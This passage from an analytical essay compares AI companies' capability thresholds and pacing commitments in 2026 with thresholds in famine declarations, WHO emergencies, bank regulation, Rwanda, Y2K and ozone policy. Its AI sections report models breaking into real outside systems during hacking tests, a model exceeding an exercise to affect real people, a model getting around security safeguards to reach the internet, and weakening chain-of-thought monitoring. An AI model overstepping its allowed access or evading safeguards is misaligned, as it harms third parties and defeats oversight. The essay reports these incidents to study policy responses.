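In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. Even the longer wait, Gould and Bostock's 126 days, is only about a third of a year. Lifland thinks many years are necessary and would limit the computing power companies can use for AI research. Amodei is open to such limits but prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. His plan therefore sets routine delays by calendar time but bases the harder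 decisions on capability thresholds.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company can tolerate a short wait more easily than its rivals can, and it chooses the length. This is a good argument for having a regulator set the waiting period, but not for rejecting a waiting period altogether.

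### Anthropic's test incidents

The incidents of 2026 showed a limit of learning from released products. Models broke into real systems while developers and outside testers were measuring their hacking ability with the usual safeguards reduced or removed. Customers would never have used the models under those conditions.

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside company's test setup had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found the incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts.

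That search missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out and found no further cases of similar severity. The result is reassuring about how common such incidents were, but less so about monitoring, because the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

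On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time but no longer is. The institute changed this practice because of the incident, without first having to decide how capable Mythos 5 was.

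By the end of August, Anthropic had changed some of its alignment and security practices. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, which rationalized convenient conclusions and would do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in documents published with earlier models.

This case is awkward for the continuous view. The company had studied its current models and found early signs of the problem, as that view recommends, but the tests still went wrong. Observing a fault doesn't lead to a safeguard unless someone has to act on it. A threshold can create that duty, but so can an ordinary rule that staff must check the internet connection before every hacking test, and the rule would probably have helped more here.

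### The official inquiries

Regulators began asking questions after the companies disclosed these incidents. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry that began that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

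The FTC was using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it could begin quickly, without having to show that a model had crossed a compute or capability threshold. But that power is poorly suited to dangers that no company has yet caused or misdescribed. An inquiry is also not itself a safeguard, though it may lead to one months later or persuade companies to be more careful in the meantime.

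By mid-October, according to The Next Web, the European Commission had also asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can respond to an incident within weeks but has no power under the Act to regulate the tests themselves.

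### Time from warning to action

The dates allow a rough comparison of how quickly people acted.

| Measure | Warning | Time from warning to measure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's staged release, 2019 | OpenAI's own worries about misuse | None, since the measure began when OpenAI announced the model |
| Anthropic's changes to its practices, August 2026 | The break-in of January 2026 | About seven months, or a month from the first disclosure |
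| FTC subpoenas, public by mid-October 2026 | OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July | Less than three months |
| European Commission's questions, by mid-October 2026 | The same disclosure | Less than three months |
| European Commission's formal investigations, planned for December 2026 at the earliest | The same disclosure | More than four months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait and pretraining delay, November 2026 | The employees' statement of July | About four months, or eleven weeks from Amodei's first essay |

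Only GPT-2's staged release and Anthropic's November measures came before the harm they were meant to prevent. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the pretraining delay, and there is no reason to doubt that it had several causes. But the summer's incidents probably made the delay easier to justify. In his September essay, he listed loss of control among the main risks of AI and linked to Anthropic's account of its incidents.

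OpenAI acted much faster at its Critical threshold, tightening its controls the day after it found that Astra might qualify. The comparison is somewhat biased toward thresholds. The response time at a threshold starts with a test result, which may come long after the model gained the ability, whereas in several of these cases it starts with a break-in or its disclosure. OpenAI had also spent the previous weeks responding to its own breach. Still, people without a threshold often waited for an accident, so the cases give little support to the idea that people act early once they stop waiting for a threshold.

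### A promise to stop without a stated line

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist described AI as an intellect that people do not fully understand (Pachocki, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). Pachocki expects that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *An Alien Mind*).

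Pachocki also gives a good reason not to wait for AGI. A model can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing people at enough things, even if it doesn't match them at everything. He adds that it is getting harder to tell exactly how capable a model is, which is a problem for capability thresholds too.

His promise can cover dangers that OpenAI's thresholds miss. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) reports that he admitted chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable, as OpenAI had already found with Astra. A safeguard can therefore weaken without the model crossing any threshold for biology or hacking, and a company free to stop whenever it sees the need could respond to that.

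The phrase "as needed" does not specify what evidence would show the need or who would judge it. If OpenAI continues scaling, it can say that holding back was unnecessary. Pachocki also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Three months later, outsiders could not tell from those words whether that period had ended.

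OpenAI also had strong reasons to continue. On the day Pachocki published the essay, the company reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). A company loses more by holding back its newest models when its research depends more heavily on them.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has acted on Pachocki's promise since then. Lotz reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. That could be an example, but the description also resembles the Hugging Face breach, so Lotz may be referring to the summer's pause. In either case, OpenAI stopped after an incident had shown that it needed to.

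Pachocki, who made the promise, does not think it is enough. In Mowshowitz's summary, he says that OpenAI cannot manage the problem alone and calls for international coordination to enforce commitments to formal safety bars. He later proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss.

Amodei's promise is even harder to test. He calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the race while raising its standards. If so, Anthropic would be slow to conclude that nobody could build AI safely.

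Anthropic has restricted access to some of its models without a public accident or a declared threshold. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were not good enough for more capable models. It also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. In these cases the company asked whether its safeguards were ready, which engineers can test more directly than whether AI in general is safe.

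The pretraining delay combines such a judgement with a date. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic still judges its own progress, but it has to decide by then, so outsiders know when to ask what it decided and why.

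## Thresholds in famine relief, public health, banking and other fields

Governments and aid agencies used thresholds for dangerous events long before AI companies did, and official inquiries have examined what happened at several of these thresholds. This section compares six cases on four points: whether people could observe the threshold in time, whether they had agreed on a response, who declared that it had been crossed and what incentives they had, and what anyone did beforehand.

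### Famine in Somalia

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which UN agencies, charities and governments share, ranks hunger in five phases. An area reaches the fifth, famine, when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and hunger and disease kill at least two people in every 10,000 each day. The last criterion makes the threshold late by design, because in a region of a million people, at least 200 would be dying every day before the IPC could call it a famine.

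The UN declared famine in two regions of southern Somalia on 20 July 2011. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* describes 11 months of escalating warnings before that date and calls them "sufficient, timely, and robust". Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, estimated that the emergency caused about 258,000 excess deaths, 133,000 of them among children under five. These deaths began to mount in October 2010, more than nine months before the declaration.

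Aid groups often say that half of the deaths came before the declaration, a figure that Axios' *Famine at Somalia's door* (2022) repeats. Checchi and Robinson estimate more than 20,000 excess deaths a month from May to September 2011, which means that anywhere from about 20% to 80% of the total could have come before the declaration on 20 July. Half is a reasonable guess, but these estimates do not establish it.

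The IPC's lower phases are supposed to prompt action too. In Somalia, according to Checchi and Robinson, substantial aid arrived only once deaths and malnutrition had reached fifth-phase levels. Donors had the warnings and some means to act but waited, as the delay hypothesis predicts. One reason was that they found it hard to act on forecasts that gave only probabilities.

Other obstacles would have slowed aid under any system of thresholds. Restrictions on relief agencies and fighting cut off much of the population, and American anti-terrorism law kept aid out of the south. Even so, the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, Philippe Lazzarini, told UN News (2013) that "we could have done more before famine was declared".

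Checchi and Robinson suggested moving the year's first round of surveys from June and July to between February and April. In the timing model used earlier, this would put a test nearer the point where conditions usually start to worsen, without shortening the interval between tests. They also wanted extra surveys whenever anyone suspected a deterioration.

A famine declaration places no binding duty on other countries, according to Devex, which compares it to a siren. Governments may still resist a declaration. When Somalia came close to famine again in 2022, a Somali official told Devex that declaring one could "throw a wrench" in longer-term programmes and frustrate the donors who supported them. The Los Angeles Times' *A look at famine and its toll* (2022) reports that conflict and politics often prevent anyone from collecting the data a declaration needs.

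The IPC never confirmed a famine in that later crisis. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* estimates 71,100 excess deaths from January 2022 to June 2024, with an uncertainty range of 28,200 to 125,100. That is far fewer than in 2011, perhaps partly because aid came earlier, but still a very large number for a crisis that stayed below the threshold.

### The disputed classification in Gaza

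On 22 August 2025 the IPC announced a famine in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City, for the period from July to mid-August. CSIS's *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine* counts it as the fifth famine classification since the IPC began in 2004. The IPC's Famine Review Committee, a group of outside experts who check the local analysts' work, made the decision. Israel, which was fighting Hamas there and controlled most supply routes, rejected the finding and disputed each kind of evidence behind it.

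The malnutrition threshold for famine is 30% of children under the usual test, which compares a child's weight with their height. Nobody had a recent random survey of this kind for Gaza, so the IPC Famine Review Committee used measurements of children's upper arms, for which the IPC's default threshold is 15%. The two thresholds are equivalent only if the weight test finds about twice as many malnourished children as the arm test. *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), by COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calculated that the ratio in the Middle East is 1.3, which would raise the arm threshold to about 23% (30/1.3). The committee's *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025) replied that nine surveys in the region gave a ratio of 1.9, which supports a threshold of about 16%. The committee had used 15% in Gaza since March 2024,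 and in four of five reviews it had not found malnutrition at the famine level.

Much of the data came from clinics and feeding programmes. Israel argued that malnourished children were more likely to go to these places. It also said that the complete July figures showed 12.2% malnourished, below even the 15% level. The committee thought the data more likely to understate the problem, because screening often left out children already in treatment and included many who were receiving extra food. Israel also objected that the committee had based its finding on a larger dataset than the one it published. The committee said the differences were small and did not change the result.

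Israeli officials wrote that a real famine in Gaza City would have killed 100–200 people a day through malnutrition, and that far fewer deaths had been recorded. The IPC classified the famine "with reasonable evidence". According to FEWS NET (2025), the American famine-warning service, this means direct evidence for two of the three criteria and a judgement that the third has probably been met. The local analysts could not reach a conclusion on deaths, so the committee made that judgement itself.

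Both sides had something at stake. Israel faced pressure to let in more food and accusations about its conduct of the war. The IPC's partners include aid agencies that wanted more supplies let in, and Israel accused some committee members of political bias. Aid organisations had planned a proper household survey during the ceasefire of early 2025, but fighting resumed before they could do it.

A survey in 2026 reopened the argument. It found acute malnutrition in only 0.5% of children, according to *New UNICEF-Led Data Undermines Claims of Gaza Famine* (Reingold, 2026). The fieldwork ran from 31 May to 15 June and left out about 17% of the population, whom the teams could not safely reach (UNICEF, *Gaza SMART Survey 2026*, 2026). The survey is good evidence about the areas it covered in June 2026, but it cannot show what conditions were like ten months earlier. IPC's *Gaza Strip* (2026) attributes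 the improvement to humanitarian aid and still found 59% of the population in crisis or worse.

The Famine Review Committee also described a cycle in Gaza in which restrictions on supplies increased hunger, the IPC issued an alert, more food entered, and restrictions returned a few months later. If that account is right, the alerts prompted only enough action to move conditions somewhat away from the threshold. People can treat a threshold as the level to stay just below, which would have meant prolonged severe hunger there.

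The threshold was also hardest to apply where conditions may have been worst. In *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025), the IPC Famine Review Committee judged North Gaza to be as badly off as Gaza Governorate or worse, but did not classify it because there was too little evidence.

### Ebola and Covid-19

The top-level alert of the World Health Organization (WHO) is the public health emergency of international concern, which the director-general declares on the advice of an emergency committee. The director-general declared one for the Ebola outbreak in West Africa on 8 August 2014, about four and a half months after Guinea reported the disease. WHO had counted roughly 1,700 cases by then. The final count was over 28,000, so about 94% of the recorded cases came after the declaration.

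The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of independent experts, found that WHO's judgements about whether to declare an emergency delayed its use of other procedures. This is some of the most direct evidence for the delay hypothesis in any field, because those procedures did not legally depend on a declaration.

The panel also said that WHO's leaders hesitated because they worried about challenging governments and damaging the affected countries' economies, and because critics had accused them of overreacting to swine flu in 2009. The economic worry was justified, since more than 40 countries went on to impose travel or trade restrictions that WHO had not recommended. These restrictions also made it harder to get staff and supplies in. Governments that expect such restrictions when an outbreak crosses the threshold have a reason to hide it, which makes the crossing harder to detect.

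Senior leaders either did not hear the warnings from experienced staff or were not persuaded by them. As with the missed signs before the Hugging Face breach, a lower threshold would not have fixed this.

However, the panel objected that WHO faced "a single binary decision", and proposed an intermediate alert that would engage other countries earlier. Joanne Liu, the head of Médecins Sans Frontières, told CMAJ that without an earlier trigger "we’re always going to wait for the catastrophe to happen". WHO passed the idea to a review committee, which supported it in 2016. Governments had still not adopted an intermediate alert when Covid-19 appeared.

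WHO moved much faster in 2020. China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency. It met again on 30 January, and WHO declared an emergency that day. In 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's member states had requested, concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency at least a week earlier.

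The longer delay came after the declaration. Many governments waited, and the independent panel called February 2020 a lost month. Some began to act decisively only after WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March, although that word had no legal effect under the international health rules. In the 41 days between the declaration and 11 March, recorded cases outside China rose from 82 to about 37,000. Part of the rise reflects wider testing, but at face value cases doubled about every five days. The delay after the declaration did far more harm than the eight-day delay before it.

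Governments amended the rules in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. They added a "pandemic emergency" tier above the existing one, but not the intermediate alert below it that the Ebola panel had wanted. WHO can use the new tier when there is a high risk that a disease will spread widely and overwhelm health systems, without waiting for that to happen. But a higher tier gives governments another reason to treat the ordinary emergency as less than a real one. Somalia's experience suggests that an intermediate alert alone would not have solved this, since the IPC already had several lower phases and donors mostly waited for the highest.

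### Capital levels at American banks

US law requires bank regulators to act when a bank crosses a set threshold. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, they often let insolvent lenders stay open in the hope of recovery, which made the eventual losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which limits regulators' freedom to wait.

The system depends on capital, the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts. Under the original rules, a bank whose capital fell below 8% of its assets, weighted by risk, counted as undercapitalised and had to submit a plan for restoring its capital and accept limits on growth. If its tangible equity, a stricter measure of capital, fell to 2% of total assets, regulators normally had to take it over within 90 days.

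This is close to an ideal if-then commitment. Banks report the numbers every quarter, the law specifies the response, and regulators need a documented reason to depart from it. Yet the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Bank Regulation* (2011) that the system had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. Every bank that went through the process because it was short of capital and then failed during the crisis cost the fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through the process. The fund's balance fell to minus $20.9 billion at the end of 2009.

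The GAO blamed the choice of indicator. Problems with a bank's loans, earnings or management usually appear before its capital falls, because a bank reduces its capital only when it records the losses. By the time capital falls below the threshold, the bank may be beyond rescue. The GAO found that measures of earnings, loan quality and liquidity helped to predict failure, and it recommended that regulators consider additional triggers.

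Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023 showed how late a bank's reported capital can reveal trouble. At the end of 2022 the bank had about $16 billion of equity and about $15 billion of bond losses that accounting rules allowed it to leave out of its results. It still counted as well capitalised when depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed it the next day.

Regulators already had the power to act before a bank reached the threshold, and examiners often found problems early, but the GAO found that the timing of enforcement was inconsistent. A compulsory threshold made the last steps more reliable but did little to improve the earlier ones. Most of the regulators and others the GAO consulted still thought the system was useful, because it encouraged banks to hold more capital and made closures more orderly. The first benefit is easy to overlook because banks that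 raise capital to stay above the threshold don't appear among the failures.

### The word "genocide" in Rwanda

In Rwanda, the threshold was a legal term, "genocide," whereas officials in the previous cases had numbers to argue about. The 1948 Genocide Convention commits its members to prevent and punish genocide, but it does not specify what a distant government must do to prevent it.

The killing in Rwanda began on 7 April 1994 and lasted about 100 days. The UN's usual estimate is that 800,000 people died, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Eighty-six days before the killing began, the commander of the UN peacekeepers reported an informant's claim that militias were registering Tutsi in order to kill them. UN headquarters refused him permission to seize the militias' weapons. Two weeks into the killing, the Security Council voted to cut the peacekeeping force from about 2,500 to 270.

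American officials were meanwhile worried about using the word "genocide". A Pentagon discussion paper of 1 May, later declassified, warned that a "genocide finding could commit" the government "to actually 'do something'". On 21 May the secretary of state, Warren Christopher, authorised officials to say that "acts of genocide" had occurred. He accepted the word itself on 10 June, 64 days after the killing began.

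The dispute hypothesis fits this case better than any other here. Officials who could recognise what was happening avoided the term because they thought using it might oblige them to act. They may have been wrong, since a State Department legal analysis in May concluded that such a statement would have no particular legal consequences. The duty they feared was vague and gave them no plan to follow once they used the word.

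It is less clear that the argument over the word "genocide" caused the inaction. Eighteen American soldiers had died in a battle in Somalia six months earlier, and the administration had little wish to enter another African conflict and might have stayed out whatever anyone called the killing. Ten years later, Colin Powell, by then secretary of state, said that genocide had taken place in Darfur, in western Sudan, and added that "no new action is dictated by this determination".

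Governments were slow to send troops to Rwanda even after they agreed to act. The Security Council approved a force of 5,500 on 17 May 1994. According to the UN's 1999 independent inquiry, only 550 troops were there on 25 July, after the genocide had ended. An earlier declaration of genocide would therefore have saved fewer people than the extra time suggests, unless governments had also had troops ready to send.

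### The year-2000 problem

Many early computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Programmers knew exactly when this would happen, and the computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about it in print in 1971. But with the date still far away, most organisations did little for another two decades. They expected to replace their software before 2000, and a manager who paid for repairs early got no visible benefit.

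The fixed date helped Y2K planners once it was close. Nobody could postpone 1 January 2000 or argue about whether it had arrived, so planners could work backwards from it. The US government set a deadline of 31 March 1999 for repairing and testing critical systems, which left nine months for late work. Agencies reported that 92% of these systems were ready by then and 99.9% by mid-December. The Commerce Department estimated total American spending, public and private, at about $100 billion.

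The nine-month margin made the date useful. Agencies treated 1 January as their deadline, and officials published regular progress reports that made it embarrassing to fall behind. Nobody had to declare an emergency and risk being wrong.

Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about why. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending was unnecessary, because countries and small businesses that had done little also had few problems. Defenders of the effort reply that those who started late relied less on computers or benefited from repairs that software companies had already made. Both explanations are probably partly right. The Famine Review Committee similarly says people should judge its forecasts effective, not inaccurate, if they prompt action that prevents the predicted harm. That is reasonable, but it makes such forecasts hard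 to prove wrong.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments protected the ozone layer without agreeing on how much ozone loss would be dangerous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which none of the models had predicted.

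The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, thirteen years after the first warning. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% and eventually by half. Chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have kept rising under those cuts alone. But the treaty also required governments to review the rules at least every four years in light of new science, and they tightened the rules more often than that.

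| Agreement | Limit on the main CFCs in industrial countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of 1986 levels from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996 |

In five years, governments went from promising to halve CFC use by 1998 to promising to end nearly all of it by 1996. They could do this quickly because the treaty let a large majority tighten limits on gases it already covered, without a new round of ratifications. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, countries had phased out almost 99% of the substances the treaty restricts, and ozone should recover to 1980 levels over most of the world by about 2040.

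The treaty also gave governments a reason to join by restricting members' trade in the controlled gases with countries that stayed out. Scott Barrett, who later ran the threshold games with Astrid Dannenberg, argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this turned participation into a coordination problem, in which the remaining countries were better off joining once enough others had. As in the proposed fine for withheld chips, enforcement provided the incentive to cooperate that would otherwise have had to come from a known danger point.

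It also helped that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and that the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits as it developed substitutes. Atmospheric chlorine also changed slowly enough for reviews every four years to be useful. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 4,000-fold in four years, so an AI agreement would need much more frequent reviews, or limits that tighten automatically unless governments agree to relax them.

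### The cases side by side

| Case | Could people observe the threshold in time? | Had they agreed on a response? | Who declared it, and with what incentive? | What did they do before it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | Often not; it counts deaths, and war prevents surveys | Only in general terms | Expert bodies; governments may resist | Ample warnings, but little aid in Somalia; repeated short-lived aid in Gaza |
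| WHO emergencies | Late for Ebola, sooner for Covid-19 | Partly; many countries ignored the advice | WHO, wary of offending governments | Procedures unused for Ebola; little preparation for Covid-19 |
| Bank capital | Yes, but it lags behind the trouble | Yes, in law | Regulators, with limited freedom to wait | Inconsistent enforcement |
| Rwanda | Yes | No; the duty was vague | Governments that did not want to intervene | Refused a raid and cut the peacekeeping force |
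| Year 2000 | Yes, decades ahead | Yes, for each system | Nobody needed to | Little until the 1990s, then extensive repairs |
| Ozone | There was no agreed danger point | Yes, a schedule with reviews | Nobody needed to | Banned some sprays |

These cases are well known because they went notably well or badly, so their success rate is a poor estimate of how often thresholds work. It is also harder to set a threshold for AI than it was in some of these cases. AI has no fixed date like 1 January 2000, and measures of dangerous capability are less settled than measures of famine, which were themselves still disputed by experts in Gaza after two decades of use.
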